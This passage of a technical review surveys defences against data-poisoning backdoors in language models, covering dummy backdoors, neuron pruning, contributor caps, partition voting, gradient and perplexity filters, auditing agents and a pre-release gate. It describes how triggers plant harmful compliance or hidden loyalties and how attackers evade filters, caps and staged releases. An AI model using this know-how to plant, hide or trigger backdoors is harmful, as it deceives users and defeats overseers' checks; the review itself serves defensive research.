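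The study first tested whether two triggers with the same purpose share mechanisms inside the model. It measured how each trigger changed the model's activations and compared the directions of the changes using cosine similarity, where 1 means identical directions. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, such as an inserted word and a sentence structure. Some of that similarity may arise because both triggers lead to similar answers.

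For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 200 poisoned ones that taught the models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They then planted the dummy backdoor with 200 examples and removed it with another 200. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 99 harmful requests.

| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
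|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| Removing the smallest half of the fine-tuned weights | 75% | 92% | 71% |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 83% | 88% | 69% |
| BEEAR, an earlier removal method | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

BEEAR did fairly well against the random string, but it cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor raised that model's score slightly but lowered Mistral-7B's from about 4.6 to 4.0 or 4.2. The study counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so a model that refused too often would look very safe. The main tests didn't check how often the treated models refused harmless requests.

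The method also removed three unknown backdoors at once, and it worked against a trigger split into two parts. Its main weakness is that the developer has to guess the attacker's purpose. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user didn't reliably remove a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. A developer could plant dummies for several purposes, but this would take more work and pose more risk to the model's general quality. The researchers also didn't test the method against an attacker who knows about it and designs a backdoor that works differently inside the model.

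Bouger and colleagues also found that whether removing one backdoor removes another depends on what the backdoors do. In their Llama-3.1-8B model with eight backdoors, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French one. The two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others. Across the eight, a backdoor disappeared when training to remove another changed the model's activations in nearly the same way as removing that backdoor directly (rank correlation 0.93). However, all eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore odd groups of three words.

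Rachapudi and colleagues try to remove a backdoor without guessing its purpose. Their method teaches the model new, harmless science questions, then makes it unlearn them while it continues to train on ordinary trivia questions. Attack success rates in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters fell from above 93% to below 1%, although the models also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. It's surprising that forgetting science questions would erase a backdoor, and the study doesn't report what the trivia training achieves alone, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the unlearning.

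### Pruning the parts that carry the backdoor

Pruning means removing or weakening selected parts of a network. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* proposes DeCNIP, which first searches for strings that make the model's internal response to a harmful request resemble its response to a harmless one. It then finds the neurons whose activity changes most when such a string is present, and multiplies their weights by a small factor so that they have little effect.

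DeCNIP weakens about 0.1% of a model's neurons. Across five models, it cut the average attack success rate from 65% to 3%, and the models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. A general pruning method that doesn't target the backdoor reduced the rate only to 30%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, DeCNIP reduced the rate from 57% to 7%.

The strings that DeCNIP finds are mostly gibberish with no visible connection to the real trigger, yet they work about as well. The backdoor may respond to many inputs, or the strings may be general jailbreaks of the kind that *ToxScreen* found. Weakening the neurons involved could still be worthwhile, since it would stop both the backdoor and the jailbreaks from producing harmful answers.

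DeCNIP also had help in its tests that a real defender wouldn't have. The search threshold was 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which nobody can measure without knowing the trigger. And all the backdoors had the same purpose, to make the model answer harmful requests. To find a backdoor that inserts a flaw into code, the defender would first need examples of the bad behaviour to search with.

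It is also easy to prune the wrong parts. *LLM Forensics* found that the features that best detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, although switching off certain features in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, did suppress the change of language. Similarly, Khilar found that restoring the early weights that revealed the trigger left the backdoor almost intact.

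## Controlling and screening what enters the training set

A developer can try to keep poisoned examples out of a training set by limiting how much any one outsider can add, or by inspecting examples and removing suspicious ones. Limits work even when nobody can recognise the poisoned examples. Most published experiments test inspection, though, so the case for limits is largely arithmetic.

### Limits on each contributor

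Suppose that 100 poisoned examples are enough to plant a backdoor. The developer lets each account add at most five examples to a pool, then trains on a random tenth of the pool. Each account gets half an example into training on average, so an attacker needs

100 / (5 × 0.1) = 200 accounts

Because the selection is random, 200 accounts would supply 100 examples only about half the time. The attacker needs about 235 accounts for a 95% chance. Without the two limits, one busy account could supply all 100.

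The cap must apply to training examples rather than chats, because one long chat can produce dozens of examples. The developer should also draw the random sample after the data arrive, so that contributors can't predict which examples will be used.

Both limits also discard honest data. A service with a million active accounts could still collect 500,000 examples, which is plenty for most fine-tuning. A shop that trains a support assistant on conversations with 300 customers would be left with 150 examples. The limits suit large providers much better than small ones.

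An attacker can get around a per-account cap by opening many accounts under different identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Opening 200 accounts is easy if signing up takes only an email address. Requiring a phone number or a payment card raises the cost, but at $5 an account the attacker would still pay only $1,000, which is little for a backdoor in a widely used model.

The developer can also group accounts that seem linked, because they signed up at the same time, share a payment method or submit similar text, and apply one cap to the whole group. This will sometimes group honest people, such as students on one university network. It also requires information that some providers remove before training for privacy reasons. A compromise is to replace each account name with a random code and store the key elsewhere, so staff can count an account's contributions without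 knowing whose they are.

### Provenance, separation and waiting

Provenance is the record of where an example came from. A useful record lists the account or dataset, the date, who wrote the prompt, the response and the label, and which models have trained on the example. It doesn't stop an attack, but a developer who finds one poisoned example can use it to pull everything else from the same source and work out which models need retraining.

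Keeping outsiders' data in a separate pool lets the developer apply stricter rules to it, such as never letting an outsider control a whole example. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, point out that a worker who can only write instructions for company-supplied examples is limited to clean-label attacks. A worker who can only write the responses can't insert a trigger into the prompt.

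Their experiments suggest that splitting the work could force an attacker to poison many more examples. On a small model that judged reviews, 20 examples with wrong labels planted a backdoor that worked every time. With correct labels, they had to poison about 4–5% of the positive reviews for moderate to high success, and one test used 181 examples. The two tests used different sets of reviews, so the counts are only roughly comparable. Splitting the work fails if the attacker controls both workers, or if the response comes from a model that the attacker can steer.

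The developer can also train on outsiders' data first and trusted data last. Souly and colleagues found that later clean training could weaken a backdoor, but the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived three stages of clean training. Changing the order is easy, but a developer shouldn't rely on it.

A developer can hold new contributions for a waiting period of, say, 30 days before training on them. Fraudulent payments and abusive accounts often come to light after a delay, and the developer can then delete those accounts' data before it is used. A patient attacker can wait too, so this mostly catches careless ones. A waiting period also conflicts with very fast training cycles, such as Cursor's, which takes about five hours.

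### Training on separate parts and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned the idea of limiting each example's influence into a mathematical guarantee. Their method has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of several groups, using only the content of that example.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. The models vote on every input, and the most popular answer wins.

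Adding one poisoned example changes one group, so it changes one model and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the gap by two. If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, then k poisoned examples cannot change the answer as long as

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

With 500 models and a vote of 380 to 120, the answer is safe against up to 129 poisoned examples. This calculation assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a model, however cleverly it is written. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may be assigned to a different group.

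A developer needs at least 201 models to withstand 100 added examples, and 201 is enough only if all the models agree. The developer could also put all of an account's examples in the same group. The number of models needed would then depend on the number of hostile accounts, however many examples each one added.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, but only if the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison. A general jailbreak string would not meet this condition. The guarantee also depends on how close the vote is when the prompt contains the trigger, which a developer can't learn by measuring margins on ordinary prompts.

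The method works best on easy tasks. For at least half of the test images, Levine and Feizi's guarantee held against more than 500 added training images on handwritten digits, but only nine on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, which are much harder to classify. Hard tasks need more data per model, which leaves fewer or weaker models to vote.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If the conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible method. That factor still leaves room for improvement, and *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantees by using each example in several models.

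### Why voting is expensive for text

A classifier gives one answer per input, but a language model generates hundreds of tokens in a row, and each token affects the next. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted the method to text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples of an agent choosing a tool. In the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the agent produce a different tool call. Together the models selected the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model.

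Training took little time because each copy saw so few examples, but responses were slow. With 500 models answering in turn on one graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running them all at once would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

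Voting is harder still for longer text. If the models vote on every token, they all have to wait for each result before continuing. They could instead vote on whole phrases, but models often word the same answer differently, which splits the vote and shrinks the winning margin.

For preference tuning, Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 models, so the basic guarantee could cover at most nine altered comparisons. With OLMo-1B, it could certify the first token of the response for only 46% of prompts. Attacks on preference tuning have usually needed thousands of comparisons, far more than the guarantee could cover.

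Voting still helped against a large attack. When the researchers poisoned 10% of the preference data to make a model bring up chosen subjects, such as Tesla, the attack's highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, and voting cut it to 5.7%. The guarantee can't explain this, since all 20 models had poisoned data. It may be because each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples, which would fit the evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem.

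### Counting words

Screening tries to recognise the poisoned examples. One of the simplest methods looks for words that occur suspiciously often with one answer. Raghuram and colleagues give each word w a score for a suspected target answer:

score(w) = log [P(w | target answer) / P(w | other answers)]

They keep the highest-scoring words, perhaps 100 of them, and insert each into training examples whose answer differs from the target answer. If a word makes the fine-tuned model switch to the target answer most of the time, it is probably a trigger.

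In one test, the trigger was the word "Seriously", added to 5% of the positive film reviews in the training set. It had the highest frequency score, 2.71, but the next word scored 2.34. Frequency alone is weak evidence, since a word like "excellent" also appears mostly in positive reviews. The insertion test distinguished the trigger much more clearly. Inserting it into the negative training reviews made the model call 91% of them positive, far more than any other candidate did. When the researchers checked for a trigger aimed at negative answers, the method correctly found none.

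Wrong labels and triggers with several synonyms were harder to find, so the researchers had to lower the threshold and test more candidates. Trigger phrases also require more tests. In Khilar's toy data, "ledger" appears in honest decoys as well as in the trigger, so the developer would have to test combinations of words. One hundred candidate words make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

The test model had only 80 million parameters and gave one of two answers. An assistant's responses don't fall into ready-made classes, so a developer would have to choose some, such as "complied" and "refused", and would miss a backdoor that didn't change a response's class. A trigger based on style or sentence structure may also leave no distinctive word to count.

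### Scoring unusual text

A rare string looks odd to a language model, and its perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is, rises when the string is present. A 2020 method called ONION removes each word in turn and computes

suspicion(w) = perplexity(whole text) − perplexity(text without w)

It then deletes the words with high scores. Developers can apply it to training examples or to users' prompts.

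Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, tested ONION on prompts, using four sets of questions and a backdoored Llama-2-7B. On the first set, ONION cut the success rate of a rare-token trigger from 85% to 6%. On the other three, this kind of trigger still worked more than 90% of the time. A trigger written in the style of the Bible worked at least 92% of the time on all four sets. ONION also deleted useful words, and accuracy on the first set fell from 39% to 26%.

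Another approach scores the response as well as the prompt. An example with a wrong label should have a high loss, because a partly trained model gives that label a low probability. In 2023, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* trained a model for two passes over about 5,000 examples, including 100 with wrong labels, and sorted the examples by loss. Removing the 6.3% with the highest loss, about 320 examples, eliminated 50 of the 100 poisoned examples but also discarded more than 5% of the clean data. After retraining, the backdoor worked 35.2% of the time, and ordinary accuracy was 3.0% lower.

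The timing matters. After six passes, the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and their loss was no longer unusual. To remove half of the poison, the developer would have had to discard 53.2% of the data, compared with 22.4% using a model that had not been fine-tuned. A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned has no direct way to find the best time to measure the loss. The method should also work less well on poisoned examples with correct labels, because these usually have a low loss.

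### Filtering by gradients

GradSentry, published in May 2026, screens examples using their gradients. An example's gradient is the change to the weights that the example calls for. The paper argues that a clean example mostly reinforces a few directions the model already uses, while a poisoned one has to preserve the normal task and also link the trigger to a new response, which should spread its gradient over more directions.

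The method has four steps:

1. It computes the gradient of one example's loss for the model's final layer, which turns internal states into scores for the next token.
2. It finds the sizes of the 16 strongest directions in part of that gradient, σ₁ to σ₁₆, and converts them to shares, p_j = σ_j / Σσ.
3. It calculates H = −(Σ p_j log p_j) / log 16, which is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all 16 are equal.
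4. It looks for a dip between the low and high scores in the dataset and removes every example above it. If there is no clear dip, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues compared GradSentry with two methods that cluster examples. The main tests used four training sets of 3,401 to 5,000 questions and four kinds of trigger, with 10% of the examples poisoned. They also ran the filters on the same datasets without poison.

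| Method | Poisoned examples caught | Honest examples removed from unpoisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| CUBE, which clusters internal states | 98–100% | 9–43% |
| GraCeFul, which clusters gradients | 89–100% | 4–48% |
| GradSentry | 100% | 0.1–11% |

None of the backdoors worked after GradSentry filtered the training data. GradSentry also caught every poisoned example when the poisoned share was as low as 1% or as high as 90%, while the clustering methods performed poorly at those extremes. Screening took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a model with 7 billion parameters, so 100,000 examples would take about 33 to 83 minutes.

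These results are the best of any filter discussed here, but the attacks were easy to detect because every poisoned response ended with the same invitation to click on a malicious link. A search for repeated links would also have found them. The researchers attribute some of their success to this ending, which they say dominates the gradient. The experiments did not include a backdoor whose responses look like ordinary answers, which might leave a much fainter trace.

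The researchers also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and surrounded the poison with more ordinary text. GradSentry still caught all the poison. They didn't test an attacker who directly optimises the poisoned examples to get low scores, and they limit their claim accordingly.

### Defensive poisoning

A developer can also defend against a hidden backdoor by adding poisoned examples of their own. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, replaced 4% of a training set with examples that paired four harmless triggers with strings of random words. They aimed to make the model represent these triggers and any hidden one similarly. They then trained the model on 128 clean examples, with and without the known triggers, so that it learned to prefer the proper response over the random words.

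This resembles the dummy backdoor described earlier, but the developer doesn't have to guess what the attacker wants. Kim and Lee tested it on Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B against backdoors that made the models abusive or made them refuse to answer. Attack success rates fell from 36–96% to below 4%. These were large attacks that poisoned 20% of the data.

The models also became worse at following instructions. Qwen3-8B followed 90% of test instructions correctly after training on clean data, but 77–89% after poisoning and the defence. The poison caused some of that loss, since several undefended models did as badly or worse.

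A more serious problem is that the result depended on the number of defensive triggers. In a smaller model, four triggers reduced attack success to 0.5% or less, but six left it between 39% and 97%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to respond specially to anything odd. A developer can't choose this number by testing against the real attack without already knowing the attacker's trigger.

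### Review by people and models

Reading the data is the most obvious check, but few developers can read all of it. Suppose that a set of 100,000 examples contains 100 poisoned ones and staff read a random 1%. The chance that their sample includes at least one poisoned example is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

The reviewer then has to recognise the poisoned example. If reviewers recognise only one in five of those they read, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. Reading 3% of the data would raise the chance of seeing at least one to 95%, but the chance of recognising one would be only about 45%.

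At one minute per example, the 1% sample takes about 17 hours. Reading everything would take one person roughly 42 working weeks.

Finding one of 100 poisoned examples leaves the other 99 in place. The discovery mainly helps by giving staff a phrase to search for and, if they have provenance records, a source to investigate.

Reviewers do better if a filter chooses what they read. In the 2023 loss experiment, about one in fifty training examples was poisoned, compared with about one in six of those the filter flagged. A person reading the 320 flagged examples could remove the 50 with wrong labels and keep most of the rest. It may also help to group examples that share a phrase or subject, since reviewers can see patterns across 20 responses that they would miss in one. Clean-label examples remain hard to catch this way.

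A language model can read the whole set, but even a low false-positive rate can make most of its warnings wrong. Suppose it flags 90% of poisoned examples and 1% of honest ones. In the set of 100,000, it would flag 90 of the 100 poisoned examples and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones, so only about 8% of its warnings would be right. Those rates are optimistic for subtle poison. The guardrail models that Boisvert and colleagues tried on agents' training data mostly missed it.

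### When a filter leaves too much

The share of poison a filter catches matters less than the number of poisoned examples it leaves. If an attacker adds m examples to the training set and a filter catches a fraction d of them, the backdoor fails only when

m × (1 − d) < N

where N is the number needed. A filter that catches 90% of 500 poisoned examples leaves 50. That is too few if the backdoor needs 100, but enough if it needs 34, as in the experiments with Llama.

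An attacker who expects the filter can send more examples, which is why filters and contributor limits work better together. With the same cap of five examples, a 10% sample and N = 100, the attacker needs 100 / (5 × 0.1 × (1 − d)) accounts on average:

| Share caught by the filter | Examples to submit | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 400 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 2,000 |
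| 99% | 100,000 | 20,000 |

Without a cap, the attacker only has to type the extra examples needed to offset the 90% filter. A cap means the attacker also needs 1,800 more accounts, which gives the developer more chances to notice links between accounts.

The table assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every poisoned example. Real filters tend to catch nearly all of one kind of poison and little of another, as ONION did with rare tokens and Bible style on one set of questions. A filter with an average detection rate of 90% gives no protection against an attacker who uses only the kind it misses.

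*SafeTune* (2026) shows that a filter can achieve little if it leaves enough poisoned examples in the training set. The study fine-tuned models to write code that describes computer chips, and removed suspicious examples based on their meaning and structure. Filtering alone reduced the attack success rate from 94% to 91% in one model and from 96% to 94% in another. Some backdoors became less reliable, while others still worked every time. A developer who only counted the examples removed could have thought the filter was working.

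### Poison that looks harmless

Screening is limited mainly because examples that each look harmless can together teach a model something harmful. A filter or reviewer that judges such examples one at a time will find nothing wrong.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes an attacker who contributes ordinary-looking exchanges about mathematics or programming, which make the trained model more likely to repeat questions that other contributors wrote. This attack targets privacy and has no secret trigger, but it poses the same problem for a filter. In a model with 14 billion parameters, fifty poisoned examples let the attacker recover 8.8% of the training questions almost word for word, up from 2.4% without them.

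The best filter tested had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter catches with the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned, and a perfect filter scores 1. If a filter with this score flagged 100 examples in a set with 100 poisoned ones, it would catch about 38 of the poisoned examples and miss 62, more than the 50 that produced the result above.

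Reviewing many examples together may help, but only if the reviewer knows what to compare. Some triggers, like the one in the Terminator experiment, never appear in the data. Contributor limits still apply in these cases because they don't depend on what the examples contain.

### The cost to honest contributors

A filter removes some legitimate data even when nobody is attacking. On unpoisoned data, GradSentry removed an average of 2.8% of the examples. Losing that many at random would hardly matter, but filters remove the examples that look unusual, and these probably include a disproportionate share of rare languages, dialects and difficult subjects. The model could get worse for the people who wrote those examples while its average score stayed about the same.

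Developers can reduce this damage by sending flagged examples to a reviewer, or by keeping the prompt and having trusted staff write a new response. They should also be slow to ban people, because if only 8% of warnings are correct, banning every flagged account would mostly punish honest users.

The benefit is harder to estimate, since nobody appears to have publicly confirmed an attack of this kind on a deployed language model. That uncertainty is a reason to prefer measures that have only small drawbacks when there is no attacker, such as provenance records and contributor caps, which are relatively cheap for a large provider. Voting among hundreds of models multiplies the computation needed for every response, and defensive poisoning may make the model worse at its job. Both are easier to justify for a narrow, high-risk system, such as an agent that moves money, than for a general chatbot.

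## Testing and approving a model before release

A release gate is a check that a newly trained model must pass before it serves users. The developer running it usually has the training data, and a trigger planted through that data is usually in it. Standard evaluations don't use this data. Testers can draw prompts from it, trying the phrases and topics that stand out in the latest batch instead of guessing among trillions of possible strings. Someone without the data has to recover the trigger from the model itself, as the scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) tries to do.

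### An auditor that reads the training data

In October 2025, Egler and colleagues tested this idea with an auditing agent, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4) that investigates a fine-tuned model and gives it a risk score from 0 to 10. The agent could read individual training examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, and query both the original and the fine-tuned model. It could also execute code it wrote and run the HEx-PHI harm benchmark, either unchanged or adapted to what it found in the data.

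The study covered more than 1,400 audits of eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. Two attacks paired a special system message with unusually obedient answers, and two taught the model to converse in a cipher. One hid 10 bad examples among 990 ordinary ones. The other three used insecure code, insecure code tied to a trigger, and number lists written by a misaligned model. The harmless jobs included general instructions, protein data and text in Kashmiri.

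Reading the training data helps when a model has been fine-tuned on a cipher. Unencrypted harmful requests revealed little about these models, but after reading a few training examples, the agent could write a harmful request in the cipher. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer.

The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that ended in a correct detection.

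| What the agent could use | At 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Harm benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions and summaries | 43.7% | 51.1% |
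| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summaries | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and running code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The harm benchmark alone detected 19.4%, and questions alone detected 1.4%. Access to the fine-tuning data therefore made a large difference, but almost half of attacks would still go undetected.

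The 1% figure is imprecise. Each row is based on 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% rate means one false alarm, and the true rate could be around 5%. Those 100 audits also covered only five datasets. Egler and colleagues chose the threshold using the same audits they report, which tends to make a detector look better than it is.

### The backdoor result

The backdoored model in the study was fine-tuned on the insecure-code dataset with a trigger string. In one audit, the agent spotted the trigger in the data and added it to the benchmark prompts. The model then gave harmful responses to 40.33% of them, compared with 6.33% without the trigger. The agent reported the exact string and described the model as a sleeper agent.

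This dataset received some of the highest average risk scores in the study. Egler and colleagues suggest that Claude's training data probably included text about sleeper agents. They plot a detection rate for each attack and state that all eight were above zero at the 1% level.

The trigger was also easy to find. About half of the 12,000 training examples contained it, so an agent that opened five at random had a 97% chance of seeing it. If a contributor had placed 100 poisoned examples in a set of 100,000, an agent that opened 20 at random would have had only a 2% chance of seeing one.

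The attack with 10 bad examples in 1,000 is closer to what someone who contributes data could do. The agent mostly missed this attack until it could request summaries from another model, which read the whole dataset in chunks of 100 examples. In one audit, the fine-tuned model gave harmful responses 51% of the time when it received the special system message from those 10 examples. The original model did so 5.33% of the time with the same message, so fine-tuning caused most of the effect.

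### Why more tools did not always help

Adding summaries to the adapted benchmark cut detection from 47.7% to 4.2% at a 1% false alarm rate, although it slightly raised detection at a 5% rate. The drop probably occurred because a few harmless models received very high scores. A 1% rate allows only one false alarm in 100 audits, so a second high score among the harmless models forces the threshold up, and most of the attacks then fall below it.

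An agent with more tools is also better at finding faults in models that nobody has attacked. The model trained on Kashmiri sometimes tried to answer harmful requests in that language, though mostly incoherently. Another model, trained on ordinary instructions, answered a harmful request written in a simple letter code, though the original model had refused the same request. The study counts these alarms as errors because there was no attack, but a developer deciding whether to release either model would want to know about them.

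An agent may also use a good tool badly. *AuditBench* (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models with planted behaviours, such as excessive deference or a secret political loyalty. Some tools that worked well alone did not improve the results of an agent that could use them.

Egler and colleagues ran ten audits with only the data and questions, then had another agent review the reports and investigate further. This detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A single audit cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so ten audits are affordable.

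The researchers failed to distract the agent with misleading training examples, but they expect that skilled attackers could. They also expect the agent to miss some clean-label backdoors and triggers based on meaning. Newer models would presumably make better auditors than Claude Sonnet 4.

### What later studies add

Research in 2026 has mostly tested parts of this approach separately. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained Qwen-2.5 models to encourage violence or sabotage that would help one politician, but only when the user held extreme views. Auditors without the training data tried five questioning techniques, and none exposed the behaviour until the auditors knew which politician it favoured. Even then, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts. Auditors who knew what kind of user activated the behaviour, but not the politician, found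 nothing. Testing before release therefore has to pair a suspected cue with the right kind of request.

Reading the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, rated 100 random training conversations for concern. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, seven conversations got the highest rating, and five of them were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, three got the highest rating, and one of them was poisoned. Samples of 100 would contain about 12 and 3 poisoned conversations at those shares, so the highest rating missed more than half. Lamerton and Roger point out that finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, but at the lower shares a contributor could manage, a sample of 100 would usually contain none.

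Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can sometimes expose a backdoor without using the trigger. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, fine-tuned the very small model Gemma 3 270M to write code that sent its web requests to the wrong address when a trigger phrase appeared. Bulut then gave the original and fine-tuned models six ordinary coding tasks with their correct answers. At each position in an answer, a script compared the probabilities the two models gave to possible next tokens, and listed tokens that had become at least twice as likely in several tasks. GPT-6 Astra read this list along with a short statement of what the update was supposed to change.

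This method flagged 46 of 47 backdoored models, 1 of 160 separately trained clean models and none of another 80. It also flagged 41 of 48 backdoored adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and 1 of 48 clean ones. The method works because the backdoor makes the wrong address slightly more probable even without the trigger, although the model still writes the correct one.

The test favoured the defender, because poisoned examples made up 4–22% of the data and the six tasks contained the part of the address that the backdoor changed. Bulut also tried a method that inspects the weights without running the model, but it missed all 12 backdoors that altered a single character of the address. Bulut did not test either method against an attacker who knew about it.

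*CANARY* (2026) argues that when 1–5% of the data is bad, a model's generated text does not show harmful behaviour, but its internal states already contain traces of it. This is compatible with Bulut's result, which came from small changes in probability that would rarely alter the text. *Diff Mining* (2026) also compares the output scores of two models, and reports that it identifies hidden training objectives better than an earlier method based on activations.

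However, a broad comparison can easily find the wrong difference. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two comparison methods on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this and instead reported that the model's answers were shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of fine-tuning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests that a comparison could have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release. That is plausible for a change that affected ordinary conversations, but much less plausible for a backdoor with a narrow trigger.

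If a tester already suspects a behaviour, a little extra training may help confirm it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3–25% of a model's parameters on the suspected behaviour, which brings it out more strongly in models that already have it.

### A release gate in eight steps

The steps below combine these results with ordinary security practice. No published experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence.

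| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Freeze and log the data batch | Judgement |
| 2. Derive candidate cues from it | Evidence: Egler and colleagues' agent did much better with the data |
| 3. Compare the old and new models with and without each cue | Evidence, mostly from small models or heavily poisoned data |
| 4. Require sign-off | Judgement |
| 5. Release in stages | Judgement, and weak against a hidden trigger |
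| 6. Limit the model's permissions | Evidence: an agent backdoor that needed a particular tool failed without it |
| 7. Monitor | Mixed evidence: automated judges caught anywhere from all to none of agents' malicious actions |
| 8. Roll back, and retrain without the suspect batch | Rollback has worked in practice, and the retraining plan is judgement |

Freezing a batch means nobody can change it after the checks begin. The developer can store the batch's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any example changes, along with the training settings and the starting model. The release tests should run on the exact model file that will serve users, because Pallakonda and colleagues warn that someone compressing a model for redistribution could add a backdoor in the process. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* shows that harmless training can strengthen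 an existing backdoor, so the developer should also repeat the tests after each later stage of training.

To find candidate cues, staff can compare the new batch with earlier ones, looking for phrases, topics, dates, languages and system messages that are newly common, come from few accounts, or often occur with one kind of response. The candidates should also include anything that screening flagged before training. Some triggers never appear in the data, so staff also need a fixed list of conditions to vary, such as future dates and different tools. Pallakonda and colleagues recommend varying these conditions in a stress test and testing more intensively wherever the model's behaviour begins to shift.

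For each cue, the tester can take a few training prompts that contain it and make copies with the cue removed, so that the cue is tested on the kind of request it appeared with in training. The tester then measures how much the cue raises the rate of unwanted behaviour in the new model and subtracts the cue's effect on the old model, as in the strength measure from *Inoculation Adapters*.

This testing is practical even with a long list of cues. Testing a thousand cues on two models, using five prompts per cue and running each prompt with and without the cue, takes 20,000 responses. If a trigger works 80% of the time, the chance that it fails on all five prompts is only 0.03%. If 1% of harmless cues cause a false alarm, there will be about ten false alarms, and a second round with new prompts should clear most of them. Five prompts are far too few to detect a backdoor that makes bad behaviour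 only slightly more common.

The comparison still works only if the reviewer recognises the bad behaviour. A written brief helps because the reviewer can check whether a change was intended, as well as whether it looks harmful. In Bulut's test of the weight-reading method, the reviewer flagged 40 of 47 models that changed web addresses, but only 1 of 47 when the brief allowed the change.

The person who signs off on a release should not be responsible for meeting the launch date. Any cue with an unexplained effect on the model should block the release until someone explains the effect. This rule would at least have required someone to investigate the expert testers' doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

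### Staged release while the attacker waits

In a staged release, the developer gives the new model to a small share of users and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service handles 10 million prompts a day and sends 1% of them to the new model for a week, or 700,000 prompts in total. A cue that occurs once in 10,000 prompts would appear about 70 times, giving monitors a reasonable chance of catching the backdoor. But a secret phrase that only the attacker knows would not appear if the attacker didn't use the service that week.

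An uneventful trial is good evidence about ordinary faults but very weak evidence about a secret trigger, even if the trial is large or long. The attacker loses almost nothing by waiting until the trial ends, because the backdoor stays in the weights until later training removes it or the model is replaced.

Staged release is still worth doing because it limits how many people a faulty model can reach. It works best when combined with restrictions on what the model can do. A new agent might at first be allowed to read files but not delete them, and to draft emails but not send them. These restrictions protect users even if the trigger first appears a year later, provided the developer doesn't lift them just because the trial went well.

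Monitoring has to continue after the full release for the same reason. Detection rates from one experiment may not hold in other settings, and Pallakonda and colleagues caution that they tested their monitor against only one harmful action. Where privacy rules allow, staff can keep logs and search past conversations once they learn of a suspicious cue.

### Rolling back and retraining

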